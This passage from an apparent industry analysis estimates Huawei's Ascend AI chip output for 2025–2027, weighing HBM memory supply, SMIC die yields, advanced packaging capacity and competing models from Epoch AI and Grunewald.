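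The drawback is lower bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read its memory. Huawei announced 1.6 TB/s for the 950PR, half that of the older 910C and 60% less than the 950DT's 4 TB/s. The Atlas 350, an accelerator card that contains the 950PR, has only 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB/s, according to an EE Times China report relayed by TrendForce. Both figures are exactly seven-eighths of what Huawei announced for the chip. The simplest explanation, which Huawei hasn't confirmed, is that the chip has eight memory modules and the card uses seven of them, perhaps so that Huawei can sell packages with one bad module.

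### Which tasks tolerate slower memory

A language model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Prefill mostly needs fast calculation, while decode mostly needs fast memory.

The reason is how often the chip can reuse the data it reads. Both versions of the 950 can perform about 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. The 950PR reads memory at 1.6 TB/s, so it must perform 625 operations on each byte to keep its processors busy. At this precision, a model weight (a number learned in training) occupies one byte and is used in two operations for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The 950PR must therefore apply each weight to about 310 tokens at once. The 950DT has faster memory and needs only 125 tokens.

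A long prompt contains thousands of tokens, so prefill easily passes both thresholds. During decode, each user's answer advances one token at a time, so a 950PR would have to serve more than 300 users at once before its processors became the limit. Each user also adds a KV cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip has to reread for every new token. A company can run prefill on 950PRs and decode on chips with HBM.

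HiBL therefore relieves the HBM shortage only for certain uses. TrendForce, citing the Chinese outlet Mydrivers, describes the 950PR as a cheaper chip for prefill and the 950DT as a chip for decode and training. If Huawei makes too many 950PRs relative to its HBM-equipped chips, customers will have too little capacity for producing answers, even with plenty for reading prompts. They could still use 950PRs for decode, but most of the computing power would sit idle. Better software could reduce the need for bandwidth, as Epoch AI notes, although Nvidia's chips would benefit too. Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not indicate that it intends to use slower memory in all its chips.

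### Who makes Huawei's memory

HiZQ 2.0, the memory in the 950DT, is a stronger candidate for true HBM. Its four stacks provide 4 TB/s in total, or 1 TB/s each, a little below the 1.2 TB/s that Notebookcheck gives for standard HBM3E. TrendForce noted in September 2026 that Huawei had not disclosed where or how HiBL or HiZQ is made. Tom's Hardware describes the Atlas 350's memory as Huawei's own but says the supplier is unknown.

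CXMT is the obvious candidate for at least some of it. Wang and colleagues write that Huawei and CXMT "will have custom HBM" that departs from the industry standard to make up for its lower bandwidth. *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, an investor newsletter from Convequity, instead names SwaySure, which the House Select Committee links to Huawei, as the source of the DRAM. The newsletter offers no evidence for this, so the claim needs checking before SwaySure's capacity is added to an estimate.

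The evidence on what CXMT could make in 2026 is clearer. In October 2025, CXMT planned to begin mass production of HBM3 the following year, according to TechNode (2025). Zuhair, in *China’s CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei*, relayed a DigiTimes report that CXMT had sent samples to Huawei. Mujtaba, in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, then reported a delay to the second half of 2026. By June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was increasingly likely to skip HBM3 for HBM3E, partly because customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

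CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by August, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. The company had not disclosed whether any customer had qualified the memory (tested and approved it for use in products). Reuters' sources said in October that CXMT had sent samples to several chip designers and expected limited production within two months. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. That is consistent with Zakaria's judgement that CXMT's current DRAM process is good enough for HBM3 but not for later generations.

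This timetable is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs using domestic HBM in 2026. With a five-month lag, CXMT would have had to start the memory wafers by July, but in late October it was still preparing for limited production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet, even though Huawei was shipping its own HBM from an unnamed source. Epoch AI's figure is therefore probably too high, unless CXMT or another company has been making custom stacks for Huawei that these reports don't cover.

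Even a large system needs few stacks by the standards of a memory factory, so the 950DTs already in use don't settle the matter. Huawei's Atlas 950 system connects up to 8,192 chips. At four stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield, a full system needs about 41,000 stacks, which CXMT could make from roughly 2,300 wafers at the yields in the worked example. Smuggled HBM could also supply a system of that size. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November Huawei was telling some clients to find their own HBM, which suggests Huawei's own supply was still short.

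Huawei plans to disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Bandwidth is the number of data pins multiplied by the speed of each, so a stack with twice as many pins could match a standard one while using memory that runs at half the speed. That would help Huawei, whose suppliers struggle to make fast DRAM. すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026) reports that the design is in the provisional programme of ISSCC, a chip-design conference to be held in February 2027. A conference paper can show that the design works, but not that a factory can produce it in volume.

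### The case for a faster increase

Some reports describe a much larger shift to HBM. According to Digital Today, CXMT planned to switch 60,000 wafers a month, a fifth of its capacity, to HBM3 and begin mass production by the end of 2026. That is twice Wang and colleagues' figure for the end of the year. At 18 stacks per wafer, that capacity would produce 12.8 million stacks a year, enough for about 2.5 million chips with four stacks each at an 80% packaging yield. Wccftech attributes the same plan to the Korean outlet MK, so the reports may all come from one source.

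CXMT has enough wafers. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that China could easily make tens of millions of stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's capacity. Half of 300,000 wafers a month would give about 32 million stacks a year, even at the poor yields in the worked example. CXMT is also growing quickly, and TrendForce reports a forecast that it will reach 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 500,000 by the end of 2028.

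Money and equipment are less of an obstacle than they were. CXMT raised 57.9 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) when it joined Shanghai's STAR Market in July 2026, according to The Investor. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and can still buy advanced equipment from Japan for making the vertical connections in HBM. Chinese companies kept buying HBM manufacturing tools after the December 2024 controls, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. Zakaria writes that US controls don't cover the bonding equipment used for HBM. Patel and colleagues say the controls do restrict some advanced bonding machines, but that older machines can do the job more slowly.

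CXMT, however, has a commercial incentive to make ordinary DRAM instead of HBM. Its gross margin reached 87% in the second quarter of 2026, as TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026) reported, and nearly all of its sales were ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, so CXMT would have to charge over three times as much per GB for HBM to earn the same revenue from each wafer. In its share prospectus, CXMT budgeted 29.5 billion yuan for production lines, DRAM technology and research but did not mention HBM, according to Wang and colleagues. The listing raised almost twice that amount, so CXMT could afford an HBM expansion, although it did not announce one.

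The government may want CXMT to make HBM anyway. State investors hold well over 30% of the company, and Wang and colleagues already assume that government pressure will push it to allocate more wafers to HBM. They project a twentyfold rise in HBM wafers between the end of 2025 and 2028. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) attributes the decision to go ahead at such low yields to China's memory shortage. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September as memory costs rose.

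The best reason to expect faster growth is that yields could improve. If CXMT raised its overall yield from 25% to 50%, it would double its HBM output without diverting more wafers from ordinary DRAM. But its HBM3E yield was still 20–30% in October 2026, and it did not plan to expand production until 2027. Even if CXMT reached 60,000 HBM wafers a month in December, the first Ascend chips with the extra memory would finish packaging around May 2027.

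## Advanced packaging capacity and losses

To make an Ascend chip, a packaging company must join working dies and memory stacks into one device. The capacity and yield of this step are *P* and *y* in the identity for finished chips. Neither Huawei nor its suppliers publish either number for Ascend chips.

### How the parts are joined

Packaging companies first form microscopic metal bumps on the processor wafer to carry signals in and out of each die. A single die can have hundreds of thousands of bumps, as little as 0.02 mm apart, according to *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), the half-year report of SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company in Jiangyin. Packaging companies then test each die with fine probes and reject the bad ones. Advanced packaging needs this test because the finished package is so valuable, as Chen and Li explain in *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (2025), a stockbroker's digest of SJ's share prospectus.

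To make the interposer, the company etches deep holes into another silicon wafer, fills them with copper and grinds away the back until the copper shows. It bonds the good dies and memory stacks to the front, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the server. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. Some newer designs replace most of the silicon interposer with an organic layer and use small silicon bridges where the wiring has to be densest.

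Each step can fail. The thinned wafer can crack, so the company attaches it to a temporary carrier while working on it. Silicon, metal and plastic expand by different amounts when heated, which can warp the assembly and pull bumps away from their contacts. A part can also be slightly misplaced or have a defect that the earlier test missed. The company usually can't remove one bad part without damaging the others, so it has to scrap the whole package. At Epoch AI's price of $15 per GB, the memory in a failed 910C is worth $1,920.

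### How losses compound

If each part has the same independent chance *p* of ending up undamaged and properly connected, a package with *n* parts works with probability:

*y* = *p*ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 98%. A 910B has five parts (one processor die and four memory stacks), so its packaging yield is 90%. A 910C has ten parts and a yield of 82%. The 950DT has eight parts, including the two input/output dies reported in each package, and a yield of 85%.

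Small differences in *p* have a large effect on package yield. An 80% yield on a ten-part package requires 97.8% reliability per part, while a 97% yield requires 99.7%. The formula leaves out cracked interposers and warping, which affect the whole package at once. Since large packages are more likely to warp, the formula probably understates how much yield falls as packages get bigger.

### The yields that analysts assume

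Erich Grunewald's model uses a packaging yield of about 70%, while Epoch AI uses 80%. CSIS's industry sources gave 75% for the 910C. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the yield of CoWoS-S, TSMC's mature version with a full silicon interposer, at 95–99%. The table applies these yields to 2 million good processor dies and 8 million memory stacks, enough to begin packaging a million 910Cs.

| Packaging yield | Basis | Finished 910Cs | Memory stacks lost |
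|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Grunewald | 700,000 | 2.4 million |
| 75% | CSIS's sources | 750,000 | 2.0 million |
| 80% | Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| 97% | Middle of Epoch AI's range for CoWoS-S | 970,000 | 0.2 million |

Switching from Grunewald's yield assumption to Epoch AI's adds 100,000 chips, or 14%, to estimated output from the same dies and memory. The assumed yield also affects estimates of how much memory Huawei has already used. If Huawei finished 800,000 910Cs, it used 8 million memory stacks at an 80% yield but 9.1 million at 70%. An analyst who assumes a lower yield should therefore also assume that Huawei has less memory left.

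None of these figures for Huawei comes from published production data. CSIS's figure has the most direct basis, but it describes the 910C in early 2025. Yields could have improved with practice since then, and the 950 has a different mix of parts.

### How analysts estimate TSMC's packaging capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity either, but several analysts track it and can compare their results with its customers' sales. They measure capacity in interposer wafers and convert it into chips:

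chips = interposer wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Epoch AI collects industry estimates that put CoWoS capacity at 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000–110,000 expected at the end of 2026. It works out the number of packages per wafer from the size of each chip's dies and memory stacks.

Epoch AI uses the formula to work out wafers from chip counts. It estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 59% of the supply. For 2024 it estimates 187,000, close to JP Morgan's 192,000. An analyst can also use the formula in the other direction, to estimate how many chips Nvidia made from its share of TSMC's capacity.

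Packaging capacity is a good guide to output only when the lines are full. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used 98–99% of CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, but only 83–86% in the rest of 2025. Multiplying capacity by packages per wafer would have overstated output in those later months.

### What is known about Chinese capacity

No reliable public figure exists for how many Ascend packages Chinese companies together, or Huawei itself, can assemble in a month. The best evidence concerns SJ Semiconductor, which began as a joint venture between SMIC and the packaging company JCET. In 2024 SJ earned about 85% of mainland China's revenue from packaging that places dies side by side on an interposer, according to Chen and Li. Its share of the world market was about 8%, according to TrendForce's *China OSAT SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Raises RMB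 5B in IPO* (2026).

SJ's ties to Huawei are fairly clear. DIGITIMES reports that SJ received orders from Huawei, and Wang writes in *SJ Semiconductor advances 3D packaging as key Huawei partner* that SJ has completed its third factory. "Customer A" provided 74.4% of SJ's revenue in the first half of 2025, up from 40.6% in 2022. This customer is probably Huawei, though the prospectus doesn't identify it.

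SJ's revenue allows a rough estimate of its output. Its multi-chip packaging business grew from 86 million yuan in 2022 to 2.08 billion in 2024, and brought in 1.78 billion in the first half of 2025. SJ charges for processing wafers that its customers supply, so this revenue should exclude the value of the customers' processor dies. At 7.2 yuan to the dollar and Epoch AI's price of $12,000 for a CoWoS-S wafer, the half-year revenue is equivalent to about 20,600 interposer wafers, or 3,400 a month.

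If each memory stack measures 11 mm by 11 mm, Epoch AI's standard footprint, the dies and memory in a 910C cover about 2,300 mm². If they share one interposer 50 mm square, 21 interposers fit on a wafer. At an 80% packaging yield, SJ's lines could have produced about 690,000 910Cs a year. Customer A's share of that would be at least 380,000, because it paid SJ more than SJ's other services could account for.

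Patel and colleagues' figure of 653,000 910Cs for 2025 falls within that range, but the match is weak evidence. If SJ charged a third less than TSMC, it processed 50% more wafers for the same revenue. Some of the revenue came from packages for phones and other devices, and other companies may have assembled some of the Ascends.

The clearest capacity figures are for planned additions. SJ's prospectus describes an 8.4 billion yuan project to add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-chip packaging, and another to add 4,000 a month for stacking dies vertically. If SJ used all 16,000 wafers a month for packages the size of a 910C, at an 80% yield, it could make about 3.2 million a year. That is roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate of all Ascend production in 2026, though SJ will use some of the capacity for other products.

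SJ's competitors are expanding too. JCET plans to spend 7.8 billion yuan on a plant in Shanghai (Yicai, *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion*, 2026). Forehope, a smaller company, plans a 10.3 billion yuan factory (Yicai, *China's Forehope Electronic Pops After Unveiling Plan for USD1.5 Billion High-End Chip*, 2026). Tongfu has gained experience with multi-die chips by working for AMD, an American chip designer. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) reports nearly ten major projects announced between May and July 2026, worth almost 40 billion yuan.

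These investments are weak evidence about Ascend output in 2026. SJ started building two more factories in May and June, at a combined cost of 19.8 billion yuan, but they won't package chips in volume for some time. Some of the new capacity is also for cars and other markets.

### Whether packaging limits output

Packaging may not be a serious limit, mainly because China has done this kind of work for decades. Asia Times describes the industry as relatively immune to American technology restrictions because of its size and sophistication. Epoch AI also considers packaging a Chinese strength. It lists eight types of tool for stacking dies and finds that US controls leave five of them unrestricted, including bonding and inspection machines. The controls fully cover only the machines that fill vertical holes with copper. Silicon interposers also need that step, so packaging could still limit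 output even if China has access to bonding machines.

Experience with conventional packaging may not transfer easily to advanced packaging, which SJ says requires cleanliness and precision closer to those of a chip factory. SJ has a commercial reason to stress this, since several of its competitors come from conventional packaging, but its 85% market share in 2024 suggests that few Chinese companies had mastered the process at scale.

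Tool sales offer some evidence that China is expanding its packaging capacity. Besi is the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies to a wafer without solder. China's share of its sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Besi's worldwide orders that quarter were a record €250 million, more than double those of a year earlier.

As Epoch AI says, this signal is noisy. The share covers everything Besi sells in China, including machines for ordinary chips, and it can rise because sales elsewhere fall. If Chinese sales stayed at 27 while sales to other countries dropped from 73 to 33, China's share would rise from 27% to 45%. Besi's most advanced machines are also largely irrelevant to current Ascends, because Huawei doesn't plan to stack processor dies in an Ascend until 2030. Chinese companies may be buying them for memory or phone chips.

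TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) says China's access to CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, "remains severely constrained". That could be true even if Chinese alternatives were plentiful. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) attributes SJ's growth to Chinese designers looking for such alternatives.

In the first half of 2026, SJ's multi-chip packaging revenue rose only 2.6% from a year earlier, after more than doubling in 2024. The company said demand was growing but the core materials for this type of packaging were in short supply. It didn't name the materials. Full production lines could explain the slowdown, as could a shortage of substrates or HBM. If HBM was the constraint, SJ's assembly lines would have had spare capacity.

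Revenue could also have stayed flat while Ascend output grew. The two processor dies and four memory stacks in a 950DT cover about 1,300 mm². Even with input and output dies, they might fit on an interposer 40 mm square. A wafer holds about 34 interposers of that size, compared with 21 for the 910C. If the 950PR doesn't use HBM, it may need an even smaller interposer. Moving to the 950 would then let Huawei package many more chips with the same capacity.

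That relief may not last, because Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. SJ can mass-produce silicon interposers up to about three times the maximum area of a single die. In the first half of 2026 it finished developing a silicon-bridge process for packages twice that size, but it has not reported mass production. TSMC plans to reach 5.5 times the single-die limit in 2026 and 14 times in 2028.

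No public yield data exist for Chinese packages of that size. If Huawei doubled the number of parts in a 910C from ten to twenty without making each connection more reliable, a packaging yield of 80% would fall to 64%.

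## Which input limits output

Two public models combine the inputs into a total for 2026. Erich Grunewald's simulation calculates how many packages the supplies of dies and HBM would each allow, then takes the smaller number, as in the basic identity. Epoch AI's model adds up the chips that Huawei could build from each source of memory and does not estimate the die supply.

### Grunewald's simulation

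This kind of simulation draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, calculates the output, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results. For the central values, Grunewald starts with 60,000 advanced wafers a month at SMIC, assigns 75% of them to Huawei and half of Huawei's share to AI chips, and averages the die yields from three reports.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
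| Wafers for Ascend in a year | 60,000 × 12 × 75% × 50% | 270,000 |
| Good dies | About 35 per wafer | 9.4 million |
| Packages the dies allow | 9.4 million ÷ 2 | 4.7 million |
| Packages the memory allows | 7 million stacks ÷ 8 | 875,000 |
| Finished units | 875,000 × 70% | About 610,000 |

Grunewald's own result is about 590,000 units. Rounding, or the way a simulation combines ranges, probably explains the small difference. With the 2 million stacks that Patel and colleagues forecast, the same method gives about 175,000.

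The assumed inputs of 60,000 wafers a month and 35 good dies per wafer both look high. SMIC was due to reach 60,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and wafer starts for the chips finished that year would average about 40,000 a month. If 80 dies fit on a wafer, 35 good ones mean a yield of 44%, well above the 20–30% that the evidence best supports. With 40,000 wafers a month and a 25% yield, the die supply falls from 9.4 million to 3.6 million. Estimated output stays the same, because 7 million memory stacks are enough for only 1.75 million dies.

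### Epoch AI's addition

Epoch AI reaches 1.5 million units by adding four groups of chips. The last column of the table shows how many processor dies each group would require at an 80% packaging yield, and it isn't part of Epoch AI's model.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Dies required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei's HiBL 1.0, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 1.88 million |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpile, including stacks that smuggling in 2025 saved | 430,000 | 1.08 million |
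| Ascend 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.60 million |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.20 million |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 3.75 million |

The 750,000 in the first row is Huawei's reported shipping plan, so half of the 1.5 million total is a company target rather than a calculated figure. Epoch AI says its forecasts through 2028 would still be useful as upper bounds if dies or packaging ran out before HBM. The 1.5 million would also be an upper bound in that case.

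Grunewald's 7 million stacks are Chinese-made, so the 590,000 units are best compared with Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs. Epoch AI gives Huawei only about a sixth as many Chinese stacks, but the gap in units is smaller because each 950DT uses four stacks and each 910C uses eight. If Grunewald's stacks were suitable for a four-stack chip, they would be enough for about 1.2 million units, the same increase as from doubling CXMT's output.

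### How errors carry through to the total

The next table changes one of Grunewald's inputs at a time. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that Huawei could combine the same dies with plentiful ordinary memory.

| Change | Units with HBM | Units with ordinary memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 610,000 | 3.3 million |
| Half as many good dies | 610,000 | 1.6 million |
| A fifth as many good dies | 610,000 | 660,000 |
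| A tenth as many good dies | 330,000 | 330,000 |
| Half as many HBM stacks | 310,000 | 3.3 million |
| 80% packaging yield | 700,000 | 3.8 million |

The number of HBM stacks limits Grunewald's total for HBM chips, so any error in that number changes the total in proportion. Grunewald could have overestimated the die supply fivefold without changing this total. For chips that use ordinary memory, the number of stacks doesn't matter, and an error in SMIC's wafers, Huawei's allocation or the die yield changes the total in proportion.

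The fivefold margin could disappear because the die supply estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. Suppose SMIC runs 20,000 advanced wafers a month, the upper end of what Nikkei Asia's sources describe, and the yield is 20%. With Grunewald's allocation, that gives only 1.44 million dies. Dies would then limit output even for HBM chips, and output would fall to about 500,000. If there were only 2 million stacks instead of 7 million, memory would still be scarcer than dies.

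Both versions of the Ascend 950 use the same processor die, but the 950DT needs HBM and the 950PR uses ordinary memory. If CXMT and XMC supplied no HBM in 2026, Huawei would lose 240,000 950DTs but could use their dies to make 240,000 extra 950PRs, as long as it had enough ordinary memory and customers wanted the chips. An HBM shortage would then change the mix of 950s more than the total number. Epoch AI's addition doesn't account for this substitution. The older 910C has no version with ordinary memory, so its dies are useless without HBM.

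### The argument that memory is the bottleneck

An input limits output only if customers would buy more chips, and in 2026 they would. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out in China by August. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

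Patel and colleagues made the best-known case that HBM is the input that limits supply. They calculated that with enough HBM for all its dies, Huawei could make 1,175,000 units in 2025 instead of 805,000, and over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. On those figures, the memory shortage cut Huawei's potential output by about a third in 2025 and would cut it by more than 90% in 2026.

Their argument depends on four premises:

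1. SMIC can make enough dies.
2. Huawei's foreign HBM runs out.
3. Chinese HBM production grows slowly.
4. No other memory will do the job.

The stockpile shrank, but perhaps more slowly than Patel and colleagues expected. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei began 2026 with 2.8 million memory stacks, which weakens the case that memory alone limited output in 2025, because a company normally uses up its scarcest input. About a million of those stacks could have been in production, since packaging and module assembly take around two months. Huawei may have saved the rest for a year when it expected to have even fewer, or its packaging lines may have been at capacity.

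Smuggling also continued. In one method, which Stan describes in a summary of a report by The Information, a chip design firm makes processors too weak for data centres, and packaging companies outside mainland China attach Samsung and SK Hynix HBM to them. US rules classify such a package by its processor, not its memory. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops heat them to soften the solder, remove the memory and discard the processors. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. The report shows that some foreign HBM was still reaching China, but it gives no volumes, so it can't be used to estimate how many chips that memory supports.

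The premise about Chinese HBM has held up best, since volume production still hadn't begun in late November 2026, according to Downing. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Korean memory. Huawei would have little reason to plan a flagship around smuggled memory if it expected plenty of Chinese HBM in early 2027.

The claim that AI chips need HBM was wrong for processing prompts, which is a large use, because the Ascend 950PR can do it with slower memory. The claim still looks mostly right for training and for producing answers. A memory bottleneck would therefore limit only some Ascend chips, so a forecast of total output based on it also needs to state how many chips use HBM.

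### What prices suggest

If one input is scarce and the others are plentiful, buyers will pay far more than usual for it, because each extra piece lets them finish another chip. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan said that an HBM3E unit cost about $4,000 in China in November 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, or $20,000 per working chip assuming a fifth of packages fail.

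Huawei's indicated price for a 950DT card rose above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) in September, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). At the broker's price, HBM would account for more than half of that. Buyers wouldn't pay so much for HBM stacks unless they could also get processor dies and packaging. This is good evidence that HBM limited output of the most advanced chips in late 2026, though some of the buyers may have been Huawei's competitors.

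The prices of older chips are harder to explain by an HBM shortage alone. Reuters reports that the 950PR rose from roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. The 950PR, which probably has no HBM, rose by a third, while the 910C, which has eight stacks, rose by slightly over a fifth. Ordinary DRAM also became more expensive in 2026, and customers who couldn't get a 950DT may have bid up the prices of other chips. But a shortage of processor dies would also have raised the 950PR's price.

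Patel and colleagues offer another sign that memory matters most. In 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or access to TSMC. Chinese officials presumably know more than outside analysts about what their companies lack. But they may also have chosen HBM because they thought Washington was most likely to concede it.

### The case that dies are scarce

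The main rival view is that SMIC can't make enough Ascend dies. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued for keeping US export controls. It pointed out that both versions of the Ascend 950 would be less powerful than the 910C. McGuire thought this could mean that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made the vast majority, or even all, of the 910B and 910C dies.

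TSMC probably made more dies than Huawei needed for all the chips it shipped in 2024 and 2025, so Huawei's output up to the end of 2025 is poor evidence of what SMIC can do.

Reports of rationing also suggest that advanced chipmaking capacity is scarce. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) cites a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese authorities were rationing SMIC's output and steering it towards Huawei. Nikkei Asia's sources say that central and local governments help decide how much advanced capacity each chip designer gets. Huawei receives the most support, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

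Rationing shows that SMIC's capacity is scarce for China as a whole, but Huawei has priority and may still get all the wafers it needs. Still, if HBM had been Huawei's only shortage, extra wafers would have been of little use to it. Huawei likely wanted them for phone processors and for the 950PR, which was due a few months later and probably didn't need HBM.

Making a weaker chip can also be a sensible response to poor yield. In the earlier worked example, a wafer supplied enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. Epoch AI rates a 950 at about half an H100, and its total for 2026 implies about 0.79 of an H100 for a 910C. A wafer of 950s therefore provides about 12.6 H100-equivalents before packaging losses, more than double the 5.5 from a wafer of 910Cs, even though each 950 has about a third less performance than a 910C.

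This reply implies that McGuire is partly right, because a company with dies to spare wouldn't need to economise on them. If HBM were the only scarce input, Huawei would want more processing power for each gigabyte of it. Compared with the 910C, the 950DT has less processing power per gigabyte, by about 15% in the 96 GB version and over 40% in the 144 GB version. Producing answers depends more on memory than on processing power, so the design may suit the chip's purpose. But it doesn't look like the design of a company with an almost unlimited supply of processor dies.

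JP Morgan's estimates most seriously challenge the premise that SMIC can make enough dies. The bank expects Huawei to get the equivalent of 800,000 to 850,000 dies of 700 mm² in 2026. Grunewald's 9.4 million slightly smaller dies contain more than ten times as much silicon, so the disagreement is larger than the fivefold margin. If JP Morgan is right and Huawei uses all the silicon for 950s, it could finish about 580,000 of them at an 80% packaging yield. Perhaps 440,000 leftover TSMC dies would add 176,000 910Cs. The total would be about 750,000 units, half of Epoch AI's estimate, however much memory Huawei had.

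A forecast of die production can be lower than capacity, though. If Huawei expects to be short of HBM, it will order fewer dies, and SMIC will use the wafers for something else. JP Morgan's low number could therefore be a result of the memory shortage rather than evidence against it. That explanation works better for HBM chips than for the 950PR.

At the yields in the worked example, the 3.75 million dies behind Epoch AI's total would take about 8,200 SMIC wafers a month, after using up the remaining TSMC dies. That is about 20% of SMIC's capacity if it averages 40,000 wafers a month, or about 40% if it averages 20,000. If only 20% of the 950's dies work, Huawei needs about 11,600 wafers a month, which is 29% of the higher capacity or 58% of the lower. SMIC can probably supply that many if Patel and colleagues are right about its capacity, but if Nikkei Asia's sources are right, SMIC would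 have to take wafers away from phones and from Huawei's competitors.

Patel and colleagues' figure of 5 million 910Cs is much less believable. It requires 10 million good dies even if every package works. At 60,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, Huawei would need 87% of SMIC's advanced capacity for Ascend. HBM can still be the limit even if SMIC can't make nearly that many dies.

### The limiting input from 2025 to 2027

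Memory was probably the main limit in 2025 because Huawei had stockpiled enough logic dies from TSMC. At an 80% packaging yield, it would have had about 2.3 million of these dies left after its 2024 production, and it needed 1.8 million for the chips it shipped in 2025. It could have shipped as many chips without any dies from SMIC.

In 2026, HBM limits output of the 910C and 950DT, while dies are more likely to limit output of the 950PR, which accounts for half of Epoch AI's total.

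HBM should limit output more again in early 2027. The stockpile of foreign HBM will be nearly or completely gone by then, and Huawei plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, reversing the order of the 950 series, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If CXMT expands its HBM capacity as Wang and colleagues expect, and Huawei gets as many stacks from each wafer as Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Chinese HBM would support about 820,000 four-stack chips in 2027. Those chips would need only about 3,400 SMIC wafers a month at the 950's assumed yield.

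The table shows what would happen if each input were half as large. The figures for 2026 start from Epoch AI's 1.5 million units, and those for 2027 from the 820,000 chips with Chinese HBM.

| Year | Input | Effect of halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Foreign HBM | About half of all units lost |
| 2025 | Dies from SMIC | None, because of the die bank |
| 2026 | Dies for the 950PR | 375,000 fewer units |
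| 2026 | Stockpiled HBM left from 2025 | 140,000 fewer |
| 2026 | Chinese HBM | Up to 120,000 fewer |
| 2026 | Smuggled HBM, both years | Up to 115,000 fewer |
| 2027 | Chinese HBM | 410,000 fewer |
| 2027 | Dies for HBM chips | Probably none |

Packaging yield affects every chip in every year. If it fell from 80% to 70%, the same parts would produce an eighth fewer chips. This effect is smaller than that of the largest input in each year, but still significant.

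The 2027 figure also depends heavily on timing. If CXMT's expansion ran six months late, the number of four-stack chips would fall from 820,000 to about 500,000. CXMT's slow start suggests that such a delay is quite possible. Smuggling could fill only part of the gap at recent prices. Half a million chips with four Korean stacks each would need 2.5 million stacks, including those lost in packaging, which would cost $10 billion at $4,000 per stack. Either there will be few 960DTs at first, or Huawei's customers will have to find much cheaper memory. Both problems will be worse if the 960DT needs more than four stacks.

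### Errors that inputs share

The number of HBM stacks is a product of wafers, die yield and stacking yield. Suppose an analyst could be wrong about each by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel out, and the combined error will typically be a factor of about 2. If all three errors are in the same direction, the combined error will be a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4. A simulation that draws the inputs independently will therefore give too narrow a range if they tend to rise and fall together.

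The factors that determine chip output are likely to be correlated. If CXMT struggles with yields, it is also likely to delay moving more wafers to HBM. SMIC and CXMT depend on many of the same foreign toolmakers, so a ban on servicing could reduce the supply of dies and memory at the same time. If government officials favoured Huawei more strongly, its share of both SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory would probably rise.

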